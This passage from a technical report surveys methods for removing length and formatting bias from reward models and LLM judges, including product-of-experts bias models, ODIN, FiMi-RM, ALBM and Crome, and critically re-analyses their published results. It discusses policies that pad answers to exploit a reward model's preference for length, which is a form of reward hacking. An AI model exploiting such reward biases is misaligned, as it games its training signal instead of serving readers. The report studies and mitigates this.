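All five judges usually identify the complete answer, but they differ on padding. Three prefer it, GPT-4o is close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leans slightly towards the shorter answer. That lean is six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. An earlier analysis of this experiment confused an answer's position with its length, which made all five judges appear to penalise padding.

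Some pairs also don't work as intended. In 16 of the 50, the text meant to be an expansion is shorter than the original. The scores also depend on the judge's instructions. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step before deciding, GPT-4o's padding score rose to +0.26 and Claude's to +0.06. Developers who use a language model to label comparisons should therefore measure the direct effect with the same model and instructions.

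### Training data that separates length from content

Developers can add comparisons in which length doesn't predict quality, instead of estimating how much of the length effect to subtract. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues label its own answer as better than an answer taken from another prompt, and they label two answers from other prompts as a tie. Answers from other prompts can be long and well formatted, but they do not answer the question, so the reward model should not reward them for length alone.

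Each original pair yields 14 new ones. Liu and colleagues took a random half of these and kept those where an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. This enlarged the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The chosen answer was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, and adding the new pairs made the lengths much more balanced.

Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It improved most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and programming. That could explain why the method does not help there, but not why accuracy fell.

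The policies changed more. When the ordinary reward model picked the best of 64 answers, its choices averaged 2,992 characters and had a length-controlled win rate of 40.5%. With the robust model, these figures were 1,770 characters and 62.8%. For policies trained on each model's preferences, switching to the robust model cut the average length from 2,416 to 1,723 characters and raised the length-controlled win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%. Leaving out the ties lowered that win rate only to 51.7%, so most of the benefit came from pairing a prompt's own answer with a borrowed one.

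Liu and colleagues argue that training on these data removes the artifact's influence on preference. A flexible model could nevertheless fit them and keep the bias. Suppose it learns

reward = relevance · (quality + 0.5 · length)

where relevance is zero for a borrowed answer. Two borrowed answers then tie, a prompt's own answer beats a borrowed one as long as its score is positive, and the full length preference remains between two relevant answers. The shorter outputs suggest that training did not end up there, but the data do not exclude it.

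Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, change the content instead. In their method, Crome, a language model lists the attributes that make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer so that one attribute improves or gets worse. The better version counts as the preferred answer. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) says that one of the two methods weakens the influence of unwanted features, while the other strengthens the influence of wanted ones.

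Crome also does some weakening. A clearer version of an answer may be longer, so the rewritten pairs could themselves teach a preference for length. Srivastava and colleagues therefore use these pairs, along with the original ones, a second time under an unrelated question and label them as ties. For a tie, the loss is

loss = −½ [log σ(Δr) + log σ(−Δr)]

which is lowest when both answers have the same score.

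The comparison used a common training set and Bradley–Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy on RewardBench was 79.1% for an ordinary reward model, 83.5% for the method of Liu and colleagues and 85.5% for Crome. Crome's lead came mainly from safety questions, where it scored 84.1% against 73.1%. On difficult chat questions it scored lower, at 65.8% against 69.2%. In a separate test with reward models that read both answers together, Crome was also more accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of edit that preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrases and added irrelevant text. These benchmarks cover many features at once, so the results do not show how much of the direct length effect remained.

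Ties helped Crome more than they had helped Liu and colleagues' method, and every version of Crome with ties was more accurate than the one without. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between an answer and its paraphrase, but warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change the content. Another version rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the loser's style. This version comes closest to isolating the direct effect. It did best on the edited answers, while ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

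Crome's theoretical guarantee assumes that unwanted features are not consequences of the wanted ones. Length violates this assumption whenever better content takes more words. Both methods still require choosing how much of the length effect to remove, because the number and weight of the added pairs determine how strongly they offset the preference in the original data.

### Formatting

The direct effect of formatting is easier to measure than that of length, because an editor can turn a paragraph into a list without changing the content. It is harder to say whether that effect is unwanted, because a numbered list can make a procedure easier to follow without adding information, whereas padding only wastes the reader's time.

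The formatting scores in Soumik's experiment are mostly larger than the padding scores, and they vary with the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +1.00 on mathematics and +0.25 on creative writing, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored +1.00 and 0.00. GPT-4o scored −0.45 on creative writing, meaning it preferred plain prose. Some of this may be because structure really is useful in technical answers. Subtracting one average formatting effect would then remove too little in mathematics and penalise lists in stories.

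To see how much of the preference people share, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the five models. If readers like these set the standard, the correction would reduce a model's preference to match theirs instead of removing it entirely. Choosing Markdown in 73% of pairs corresponds to a logit of 0.99, and choosing it in 57% corresponds to 0.28, so the correction for a judge at 73% would be 0.71. The human figure is only a rough guide, because 60 judgements are too few to rule out indifference and the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

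### When a penalty on length may be acceptable

Some overcorrection may be worthwhile if the policy would otherwise pad its answers. Suppose that quality and length among a policy's answers to a prompt are jointly normal with the same correlation of 0.6. At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, the average of any feature then rises in proportion to its correlation with the reward. Using the correlations in the worked example, the product-of-experts reward produces 88% of the quality gain and a quarter of the length growth that a perfect reward would. It is exactly the right reward for readers who would give up 0.48 units of quality to save one unit of length.

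The uncorrected reward achieves 96% of the possible quality gain in this calculation, more than the overcorrected one, but it produces much longer answers. The calculation also favors the uncorrected reward by assuming that quality and length stay correlated as before. If the policy learns to pad, answers get longer without getting better, and a small leftover preference for length keeps rewarding the padding. A small length penalty would first remove unnecessary words, and the quality term would counteract it once it started to remove content. A developer who is unsure of the direct effect therefore has a reason to subtract slightly too much rather than slightly too little.

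The argument fails if the reward model already penalises padding, as four of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested did. It also depends on what kind of error the correction makes. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define overcorrection as a correction that makes the optimised policy worse by the true reward without shifting it to another bias. They distinguish two causes. The correction may be too large, in which case shrinking it helps. In the worked example, subtracting 51% of the fitted slope removes exactly the direct effect. The correction may instead remove a part of the feature that carries real information, which shrinking generally does not repair. This happens if length indicates quality in proofs but not in yes-or-no answers. Penalising length can also push a policy towards other faults, such as unjustified confidence.

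Developers who want short answers can first subtract an estimate of length's direct effect on the reward, then apply a separate per-word penalty that reflects the value of the reader's time. If they don't make these two decisions separately, the size of the penalty depends on how strongly length and quality happened to correlate in the training pairs.

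## Building the bias-only model

The smallest useful bias-only model has one parameter, a weight on the difference in length between two answers. Larger versions add more cues, fit a curve instead of a straight line, or use a small language model that reads the whole answer. Each of these changes lets the model capture more of the bias, but may also let it capture more of what makes an answer good.

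### Choosing and counting the cues

A cue is a good candidate if an editor could change it without making the answer better or worse. The table gives counting rules for seven cues. Five follow *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. The other two, lists and headers, come from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which adjusts Chatbot Arena's rankings for the style of the answers. Chatbot Arena is a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers.

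| Cue | What to count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Characters or tokens | Using both adds a near-duplicate |
| Paragraphs | Double line breaks | Code and lists contain them too |
| Bold text | Double asterisks | Each bold phrase has two |
| Lists | Lines that start with a bullet or number | One long list can outweigh everything else |
| Headers | Lines that start with a hash sign | In some programming languages, these are comments |
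| Exclamation marks | The character itself | Code uses it as an operator |
| Word overlap | Share of the answer's tokens that also occur in the prompt | Usually falls as the answer gets longer |

Character count and token count are almost interchangeable. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the policies' outputs averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 characters per token with every reward model. If the bias-only model includes both counts, the data barely determine how to divide the weight between them. Lamparth and colleagues exclude exact duplicates from their formal analysis for a similar reason.

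Some cues rarely differ between the two answers in a pair. In the *Debiasing Reward Models* experiments, every reward model scored either 66.67% or 100% on the RewardBench pairs in which the preferred answer had less bold text, as would happen if there were only three such pairs. A weight fitted to so few pairs would be mostly noise, so developers should count how often two answers differ in a cue before adding it to the bias-only model.

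Cues also overlap, so a single model should fit all of them together to avoid subtracting the shared part twice. In LMSYS's analysis, most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers. Lists had a weight of 0.111 when LMSYS controlled only for formatting. Adding length to the regression reduced this to 0.031, and length had a weight of 0.249.

LMSYS's regression also estimates each chatbot's overall strength, so the length weight isn't inflated when better chatbots write longer answers. Developers can do the same if they know which model wrote each answer. This controls for each chatbot's average quality but not for differences in quality among its answers.

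The fitted weights hold only for data like those used to fit them. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's linear reliance on a set of cues as the weights of the best linear approximation to its scores, and note that these weights change with the distribution of answers. The fit must also allow negative weights, because Fein and colleagues found biases toward both longer and shorter answers.

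### Measuring differences within a pair

Only differences between two answers affect the Bradley–Terry loss, but developers still have to choose the scale. LMSYS observes that answers of 500 and 520 tokens are about equally long, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens are very different, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. It therefore uses

(length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

which is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval instead divides the raw difference by its standard deviation and applies tanh, a function that levels off for large values. This limits the influence of extreme pairs but treats the two examples alike.

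Neither measure quite suits a reward model, because neither is a difference between two scores, each computed from one answer alone. For answers of 100, 200 and 400 tokens, LMSYS's formula gives 0.33 for each doubling but 0.60 for the longest against the shortest. A difference between scores would give 0.67, the sum of the two doublings. The logarithm of length avoids this problem and has nearly the same effect. Half the difference in logarithms is 0.02 for the first of LMSYS's pairs and 0.35 for the second. For a count that can be zero, such as headers, log(1 + count) works, whereas LMSYS's ratio is undefined if neither answer has any.

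*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reduces length to a yes-or-no cue for whether the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one. Its method, DIR, tries to predict this cue from the reward model's internal representation, where an exact token count is hard to recover. A bias-only model takes the token count as an input, so it can keep the size of the difference.

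Scaling the inputs can also introduce a bug. Standard preprocessing subtracts the mean of each input and divides by its standard deviation. If the code always computes the chosen answer's count minus the rejected one's, the mean is the bias that the model should learn, and subtracting it makes every weight in a linear model exactly zero. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean avoids this.

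### Cues that need a judge

Tone, confidence and flattery can't simply be counted. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later extension of the Chatbot Arena method, counts emojis but uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort the tone of each chatbot's answers into five classes from very negative to very positive. The instructions tell the model to ignore the user's messages and rate how the chatbot expresses itself, whether or not the subject is cheerful.

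Each class needs its own weight because a single scale from negative to positive would not fit the results. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones (54%) and negative ones (65%). Arena suggests that some users had asked for harsh answers, with prompts such as "Roast me".

A judge reads the whole answer, so its label can reflect the answer's quality. An answer that solves the user's problem may sound more positive than one that declines to help, and Arena acknowledges that tone and quality may be correlated. Developers can test the judge by rewriting answers in a different tone with the same content, which should change the label. They can also give it good and bad answers written in the same tone, which should get the same label. Random errors in the labels shrink the fitted weight, so some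 of the bias stays in the main model.

Confidence is even harder to handle because a confident tone is appropriate when an answer is correct. Counting phrases such as "I think" and "probably" is easy and doesn't require the judge, but it misses confidence expressed in other ways. Confidence may still be worth measuring because a policy can become overconfident when developers penalise length.

### A line or a curve

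The simplest model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results. For length alone, b(y) = w · length(y), which assumes that 50 extra words matter equally in a short answer and a long one.

Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption with a method called FiMi-RM. They first train an ordinary reward model, length bias included, and then train a small network to predict its scores from length alone. The network encodes length using sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths, as many language models do for a word's position in a text. This turns one number into 32, which a few further layers can combine into almost any smooth curve. Training maximises the absolute correlation between the network's output and the reward model's scores within a batch.

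The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that it was much flatter and in some cases fell slightly, so a straight line cannot match its shape.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bias raises the score steadily by one point between 0 and 100 tokens and no further after that, and that lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 300 tokens. The best-fitting line rises by 0.26 points per 100 tokens.

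| Lengths compared | True bias towards the longer answer | Linear penalty removes | What remains | Prefers the longer, equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 100 tokens | 0.50 | 0.13 | +0.37 | 59% |
| 150 and 250 tokens | 0 | 0.26 | −0.26 | 44% |

The linear penalty leaves most of the bias among short answers and creates the opposite bias among long ones.

However, developers can't subtract FiMi-RM's curve as it is, because it was fitted using the absolute value of a correlation, which doesn't depend on scale or sign. The same curve turned upside down and doubled would fit equally well. This doesn't matter in FiMi-RM, which uses the curve only in a penalty on correlation, but to use it in a product of experts, developers would have to fit a weight for it on the annotators' choices. The network is also trained on scores pooled across prompts, so part of the steep rise could come from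 prompts that tend to get both short answers and low scores. The bend at 100 tokens probably depends on the data, which were short dialogue answers from HH, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

A simpler alternative is to make the score a piecewise-linear function of length, with bends at perhaps 50, 100, 200 and 400 tokens, and fit the slopes directly to the pairwise choices. Each answer still gets one score, and prompt-level differences cancel. Any such curve is a guess beyond the longest answers in the data, and a policy under optimisation may well produce longer ones.

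### When the bias-only model reads the answer

A small language model used as the bias-only model could find biases that nobody thought to count. But it could also learn to recognise good answers, a problem called leakage, and the main model would then get less training signal to recognise them.

Shen and colleagues take this risk. Their bias-only model reads the whole answer, with Gaussian noise added to the embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens) to hide the meaning but leave the length. How well this works depends on the strength of the noise, which they do not report. Weak noise leaves individual words recognisable. Stronger noise can hide single words but not what many words have in common, because averaging over 200 tokens shrinks independent noise by a factor of about 14. A refusal or an off-topic answer might therefore still be easy to recognise.

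Their ablation on HH suggests that much of the meaning survived the noise. An ordinary reward model built on the language model BLOOMZ scored 66.94%. In the row labeled "w/o PoE" (without product of experts), the main model scored 67.11% and the bias-only model 66.73%. In the row labeled "w/o Input Noise", they scored 67.53% and 66.58%. Both labels should probably say "with", because without a product of experts there would be no bias-only model to score, and according to the caption both techniques raise accuracy. If so, adding noise lowered the bias-only model's accuracy by only 0.15 points.

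Always picking the longer answer is much less accurate on similar data. Zhao and colleagues report that the chosen answer is the longer one in 58% of their test pairs, which come from a split of HH. If the same share holds in Shen and colleagues' test set, a bias-only model with 66.6% accuracy must be right on at least a fifth of the pairs in which annotators chose the shorter answer, all of which the length rule gets wrong.

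A second set of results, for BLOOMZ models of different sizes, points the same way.

| Size | Bias-only model | Main model |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 3 billion | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| 7.1 billion | 66.7% | 67.5% |

The bias-only model's accuracy rises by ten points with size and stays within a point of the main model's, whereas a model that had learned only length would stay near 58% at every size. Shen and colleagues describe their bias-only model as having 560 million parameters, but the ablation figures match the row for 7.1 billion. If both models in that row were that large, they lacked the difference in capacity that should have made them learn different things. In the row for 560 million, the bias-only model may have learned little besides length, but the main model is hardly more accurate.

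Shen and colleagues also trained a policy with the bias-only model as its only reward. On prompts from one of their two datasets, this policy scored higher on four of five reward models than the policies trained on the ordinary and the corrected reward. Its answers were slightly shorter than those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward, so length does not explain its higher scores. On the other dataset, it led on only one of the five. The bias-only model had evidently learned something besides length that raises reward model scores, which could be quality or another bias.

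Low capacity and a high learning rate are weak safeguards because they affect how quickly and how well a model learns, but don't prevent it from learning any particular feature. Reward models may learn length early. Singhal and colleagues tracked reward models during training and found that most of the pairs the models predicted most confidently fitted the rule that longer is better, as did most of the models' confident mistakes. But after a model has learned length, it can still lower its loss by learning content, and even TinyBERT, with four million parameters, seems to have learned useful knowledge along with shortcuts.

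Restricting the input is a much stronger safeguard. A model that receives only a character count must give the same score to a correct answer and an incorrect one of the same length, however large it is or long it trains. It still learns how quality varies with length on average, which is the problem discussed in the previous section. The protection also weakens as more cues are added, because a few dozen counts may together carry a good deal of information about quality, especially if they include ones like word overlap with the prompt.

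### Checks before training the main model

Overall accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a bias-only model is fit for use. The next table uses invented results to compare two candidates on 1,000 held-out pairs. The first scores answers by length alone, and its score always rises with length. The second is a small language model that scores a noisy version of the answer. In "matched" pairs, the two answers are almost the same length.

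| Held-out pairs | Number | Length curve | Small language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer-chosen | 480 | 100% | 85% |
| Shorter-chosen | 320 | 0% | 45% |
| Matched | 200 | 50% | 62% |
| All | 1,000 | 58% | 67.6% |

The small language model is almost ten points more accurate, but it is the worse bias-only model. It gets 45% of the shorter-chosen pairs right, so it must be using something besides a preference for length. One ordinary reward model in Zhao and colleagues' experiments got 81% of longer-chosen pairs and 57% of shorter-chosen pairs right. The closer a bias-only model comes to this pattern, the more its predictions resemble those of the model it is supposed to correct.

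A bias-only model should be right about half the time on matched pairs. With 200 pairs, its accuracy would usually fall between 43% and 57% by chance, so 62% is a warning that it may be detecting quality. It might instead be using another surface cue, such as bold text, which developers can check by matching the pairs on that cue too. If accuracy stays high, the model is probably using content.

Leakage can reduce how much the main model learns to reward correctness. Suppose annotators chose the shorter answer in a pair because it was correct, and the true log-odds in its favour are 1.0. The length curve gives that answer −0.4, and the small language model gives it +0.6. Trained with the length curve, the main model should learn a difference of 1.4 for this pair. Trained with the small model, it should learn only 0.4, and developers lose most of the credit for correctness when they discard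 the bias-only model. The main model's first training step on the pair is also smaller with the small model, with a slope of 0.35 instead of 0.60.

A bias-only model can pass both checks and still subtract the wrong amount if its probabilities are poorly calibrated, as they were for the overconfident overlap model in language inference. Developers should check calibration on held-out pairs. The longer answer should win in about 60% of the pairs where the model gives it a 60% chance. Temperature scaling can correct consistent overconfidence or underconfidence.

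Flexible models need one more precaution, because they can memorise the pairs they train on. Suppose a small language model gives the chosen answer a 95% chance on its own training pairs. If the main model then trains on the same pairs, it starts with a slope of 0.05 instead of the usual 0.5 and learns very little. Cross-fitting prevents this:

1. Split the prompts into five groups, keeping all pairs for a prompt together.
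2. For each group, fit a bias-only model on the other four.
3. Use that model to compute Δb for the pairs in the group it has not seen.
4. Train the main model on all the pairs with these values of Δb.

The difference is negligible for a length curve with five slopes fitted to tens of thousands of pairs, but it can be large for a language model. Cross-fitting does not prevent leakage, because a model that has learned to recognise good answers will also recognise them in the fifth group.

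## Training a reward model with a bias expert or a length head

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers tried at least six ways of correcting for length while training a reward model. This report has already mentioned four: Shen and colleagues' product of experts, *ODIN*'s two heads, Zhao and colleagues' FiMi-RM, and DIR, from *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) propose ALBM, which lets length count for more with some prompts than with others. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) correct for length in reward models that score single steps of a mathematical solution.

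None of the six follows the two-stage procedure, in which a frozen model that sees only length adds its logit to the main model's.

| Method | What captures the length preference | How it acts in training | Part of the final reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' bias expert | Small language model that reads noisy text | Joins the main score in the pairwise loss | No |
| ODIN | Second head on the reward model | Adds to the quality score in the pairwise loss | No |
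| FiMi-RM | Network whose only input is length | Penalty on correlation with its output | No |
| ALBM | Second head on the reward model | As in ODIN, with a weight that depends on the prompt | Yes |
| CoLD | Small language model that reads a noisy step | Multiplies the main score | Yes |
| DIR | Classifier that reads the reward model's hidden state | Penalty on how well the classifier can detect the cue | No |

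Shen and colleagues' method and ODIN are the closest to a product of experts, since both combine two scores in training and discard one afterwards. But in both, the discarded score comes from a model that can read the answer, so it is not strictly bias-only. FiMi-RM's network does take only length as input, but it learns from the reward model's scores instead of the annotators' choices and is not part of an ensemble. ALBM and CoLD also use an ensemble, but they keep using the bias part after training. DIR shares only the aim of the bias-only approach, because its classifier predicts the cue from the reward model, not the preference from the cue.

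### A bias expert on dialogue data

Shen and colleagues trained reward models on the HH dialogue data. They then used PPO to optimise three policies, each with about seven billion parameters, once against an ordinary reward model and once against the corrected one. Alpaca is a version of LLaMA that already follows instructions. The lengths in the table are probably in characters, because the outputs were limited to 512 tokens. The last two columns give the rank correlation between each reward model's scores and answer length.

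| Model | Length before PPO | Ordinary reward | Corrected reward | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

PPO lengthened Alpaca's answers by 176 characters with the ordinary reward and by 73 with the corrected one, so the correction prevented about 59% of the growth. On a second set of prompts it prevented 55%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduced the bias but did not remove it.

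A reward model's correlation with length did not reliably predict how much longer its policy's outputs became. BLOOMZ's reward model had the strongest correlation and the largest reduction, but its policy's outputs had hardly grown longer in the first place. Alpaca's reward model had the weakest correlation, yet its policy's outputs grew the most. How much a policy exploits a bias evidently depends on the policy as well as the reward.

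Human raters compared the two Alpaca policies on HH prompts. Counting a tie as half a win, the policy with the corrected reward won 57.5% of the time. The figure was 59.6% with GPT-4 as the judge and 61.4% with AlpacaFarm, an automatic evaluation platform. The same policy won only 54.2% of human comparisons against the model from before PPO. If the three policies can be ranked consistently, ordinary PPO made the answers slightly worse, and part of the 57.5% comes from avoiding that decline. Shen and colleagues say the number of samples was limited. With 200 comparisons, for example, 57.5% would be only about two standard errors above an even split.

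They also state that their policies earn higher rewards, but their results only partly support this. They scored all the policies with five reward models on two sets of prompts, and the corrected policy beat the ordinary one in 11 of the 30 comparisons. It lost all ten comparisons for LLaMA. Some of these reward models probably favour length, so a policy that writes shorter responses could score lower without being worse.

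### A quality head and a length head

If q is the score from *ODIN*'s quality head and l the score from its length head, the loss has three parts:

preference = −log σ([q(chosen) + l(chosen)] − [q(rejected) + l(rejected)])

length = |ρ(q, number of tokens)| − ρ(l, number of tokens)

orthogonality = |w_q · w_l|

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation across a training batch, and w_q and w_l are the weight vectors of the two heads. The total loss is the sum of the preference term, the length terms for the chosen and rejected answers, and the orthogonality term. The length and orthogonality terms each have an adjustable coefficient, which ODIN sets to 1. Setting w_q to zero would satisfy every constraint on the quality head, so ODIN normalises both weight vectors to prevent this.

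The trial used Vicuna-7B and 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The quality head's rank correlation with length was 0.006. Its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model.

To test the policies, *ODIN* had to deal with a judge, GPT-4, that itself tends to favour long answers. It therefore trained many policies with different settings and plotted each one's score against its average output length. The score was

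win score = 50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / comparisons

against the starting policy, so a policy with 45% wins and 25% losses scores 70. The highest scores achieved at each length form the Pareto front. A reward model is better if its front is higher, since its policies then win more often without writing more.

ODIN's front was above the ordinary reward model's at every length from 210 tokens upwards, with both PPO and ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting policy averaged 220 tokens. ODIN's lead is more convincing because the comparison favoured the ordinary reward model. A front records only the best runs, so it favours the method with more runs, and the ordinary reward model had more. Its runs also included reward clipping and length penalties, two common remedies for overlong answers.

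Tuning the ordinary setup helped less than ODIN did. A per-token penalty improved the trade-off between win score and length. A stronger KL penalty kept answers short mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, which also lowered its win score.

Eight college students then compared pairs of policies with similar average lengths, using 60 prompts per comparison. At all three lengths, from about 220 to 265 tokens, they preferred ODIN's policy to one trained with the ordinary reward and a length penalty, and their preference grew stronger with length. Scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning changed little from the starting policy's, except for a gain of about two points on TruthfulQA. Policies trained with the ordinary reward model also achieved most of that gain.

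### What the average accuracy hides

The quality head still tends to pick longer answers, despite its near-zero correlation with length. In 66% of *ODIN*'s test pairs, the chosen answer was longer. The quality head got 82.4% of these pairs right and 45.4% of the others. It therefore picked the longer answer in 0.66 × 82.4% + 0.34 × 54.6%, or 73%, of all pairs, only slightly less often than the ordinary model's 78%.

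Both results can hold because, as in the earlier example with two prompts, ODIN computes the correlation over a whole batch rather than within each prompt.

FiMi-RM also penalises a correlation across the batch, but with its fitted curve in place of raw length. Once they have a first version of the curve, Zhao and colleagues alternate between two losses, switching every eight steps:

fitting the curve: −|ρ(score, curve(length))|

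correcting the reward model: −log σ(Δr) + |ρ(score, curve(length))|

The curve follows whatever relation between score and length remains, and the reward model then learns to break it.

Zhao and colleagues compared FiMi-RM with an ordinary reward model, a fixed length penalty and their own run of ODIN. They used 30,000 training pairs and about 5,000 test pairs from HH. The next table also includes the results reported in *ODIN*. The last column is calculated from the accuracies and the share of pairs in which annotators chose the longer response, excluding pairs of equal length. For comparison, annotators chose the longer response in 66% of pairs on OpenAssistant and 58% on HH.

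| Data and model | Training | Longer-chosen | Shorter-chosen | All pairs | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, Vicuna-7B | Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 70.1% | 78% |
| | ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 69.2% | 73% |
| HH, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 65% |
| | Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 63% |
| | ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 63% |
| | FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 57% |
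| HH, Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% | 69% |
| | Length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 67.3% | 66% |
| | ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% | 63% |
| | FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 54% |

On Qwen, the four reward models differ by less than a point in overall accuracy, but the corrections did have an effect. FiMi-RM's accuracy fell by 7.1 points on the larger group and rose by 8.8 on the smaller one, and the two changes nearly cancel in the average. A reward model can therefore have about the same overall accuracy while giving a policy much less incentive to write at length.

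The split does not show how much to correct for length. A model that always picks the more probable answer exaggerates any tendency in its data, so a good model of the annotators can pick the longer answer more often than they do. For example, if annotators chose the longer answer 58% of the time regardless of content, the best predictor would pick it every time. On Gemma, FiMi-RM picked the longer answer less often than the annotators did, which could be a sign of overcorrection if the longer answers in HH are often better. Zhao and colleagues themselves question whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often value detail.

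They then used each reward model in two ways. In best-of-8, the reward model chose one of eight answers from the same policy. For DPO, it relabelled 8,000 pairs for training a new policy. Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate against the starting model, with GPT-4 as the judge, followed by the average output length in tokens.

| Reward model | Best-of-8, Qwen | Best-of-8, Gemma | DPO, Qwen | DPO, Gemma |
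|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3%, 148 | 62.9%, 179 | 58.6%, 254 | 57.4%, 267 |
| Length penalty | 69.2%, 144 | 62.7%, 158 | 57.7%, 227 | 57.8%, 250 |
| ODIN | 71.4%, 115 | 63.5%, 168 | 58.9%, 244 | 58.0%, 214 |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6%, 125 | 66.7%, 123 | 62.2%, 174 | 59.5%, 189 |

FiMi-RM has the highest win rate in all four tests, two to four points above the ordinary model. Any one of these margins could be partly due to chance, but they are all in the same direction. The DPO policies also did slightly better on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, where the average score rose from 4.44 to 4.82 for Qwen and from 3.53 to 3.99 for Gemma.

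Accuracy on test pairs did not fully predict these results. On Qwen, ODIN picked the longer answer in the test pairs almost as often as the ordinary model did, but its best-of-8 selections were the shortest of all. Eight answers from one policy differ from each other in different ways than the two answers in a preference pair do, so a reward model's behavior on one may not carry over to the other.

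### Adding length back for some prompts

Bu and colleagues argue that methods like ODIN discard too much, because some questions call for long answers. ALBM therefore keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third, which reads only the prompt:

reward = q(x, y) + p(x) · l(x, y)

The weight p(x) sets how much the length score counts for a given prompt. It is a prompt gate, as described earlier, so each answer still has a single score. Training uses ODIN's correlation and orthogonality penalties, along with a separate pairwise loss for the quality head and the length head.

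In their main experiment, Bu and colleagues used Vicuna-7B and WebGPT to compare ALBM with ODIN and with Singhal and colleagues' method of balancing the data by length. The error rates imply that annotators chose the longer answer in about 59% of the test pairs, and the figures in the fifth column are derived from that share.

| Training | All pairs | Longer-chosen | Shorter-chosen | Correlation with length | Picks the longer answer | Policy's output length |
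|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 0.51 | 74% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | −0.11 | 48% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | −0.07 | 48% | 206 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | −0.02 | 60% | 228 |

ODIN's scores again have a correlation with length close to zero, but here ODIN picks the longer answer in 48% of pairs, compared with 73% on OpenAssistant. That 48% is well below the annotators' share, and ODIN also loses four points of accuracy. ALBM has a correlation even closer to zero and picks the longer answer in 60% of pairs. A reward model with a near-zero correlation can therefore have a strong preference for longer answers, a moderate one or none.

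ALBM is also the only correction in the table that raises overall accuracy. Bu and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other datasets and with two other base models. ALBM was more accurate than ODIN and balanced data in all five settings, but it beat the ordinary reward model in only two. On Stack, for example, its accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 60.7% for the ordinary model.

Bu and colleagues give the two groups of pairs misleading names. They call a prompt "length-neutral" if the chosen answer was the shorter one and "length-sensitive" otherwise. A question that needs a long answer therefore counts as length-neutral if the longer of its two answers is wrong. Better results on both groups do not show that the third head has learned which prompts need long answers.

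Bu and colleagues tested this more directly, using questions from four Reddit communities on academia, cooking, baking and law. They lengthened the chosen answer and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured how much each reward model's accuracy changed between the two versions. They also measured how closely human ratings followed length in each community. ALBM's sensitivity to length tracked the human pattern more closely than ODIN's or the ordinary model's. Four communities are few, and the edits may have changed the content, but the result is evidence that the prompt head does some of what it was designed to do.

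GPT-4o compared answers from each PPO-trained policy with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward. ALBM's answers won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, while ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%. ALBM's answers were on average 22 tokens longer than ODIN's, and Bu and colleagues did not adjust the win rates for length, so a bias toward longer answers in the judge could account for part of ALBM's advantage over ODIN. That bias could not explain why ALBM beat the ordinary policy, whose answers were longer still.

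### Reward models for steps of reasoning

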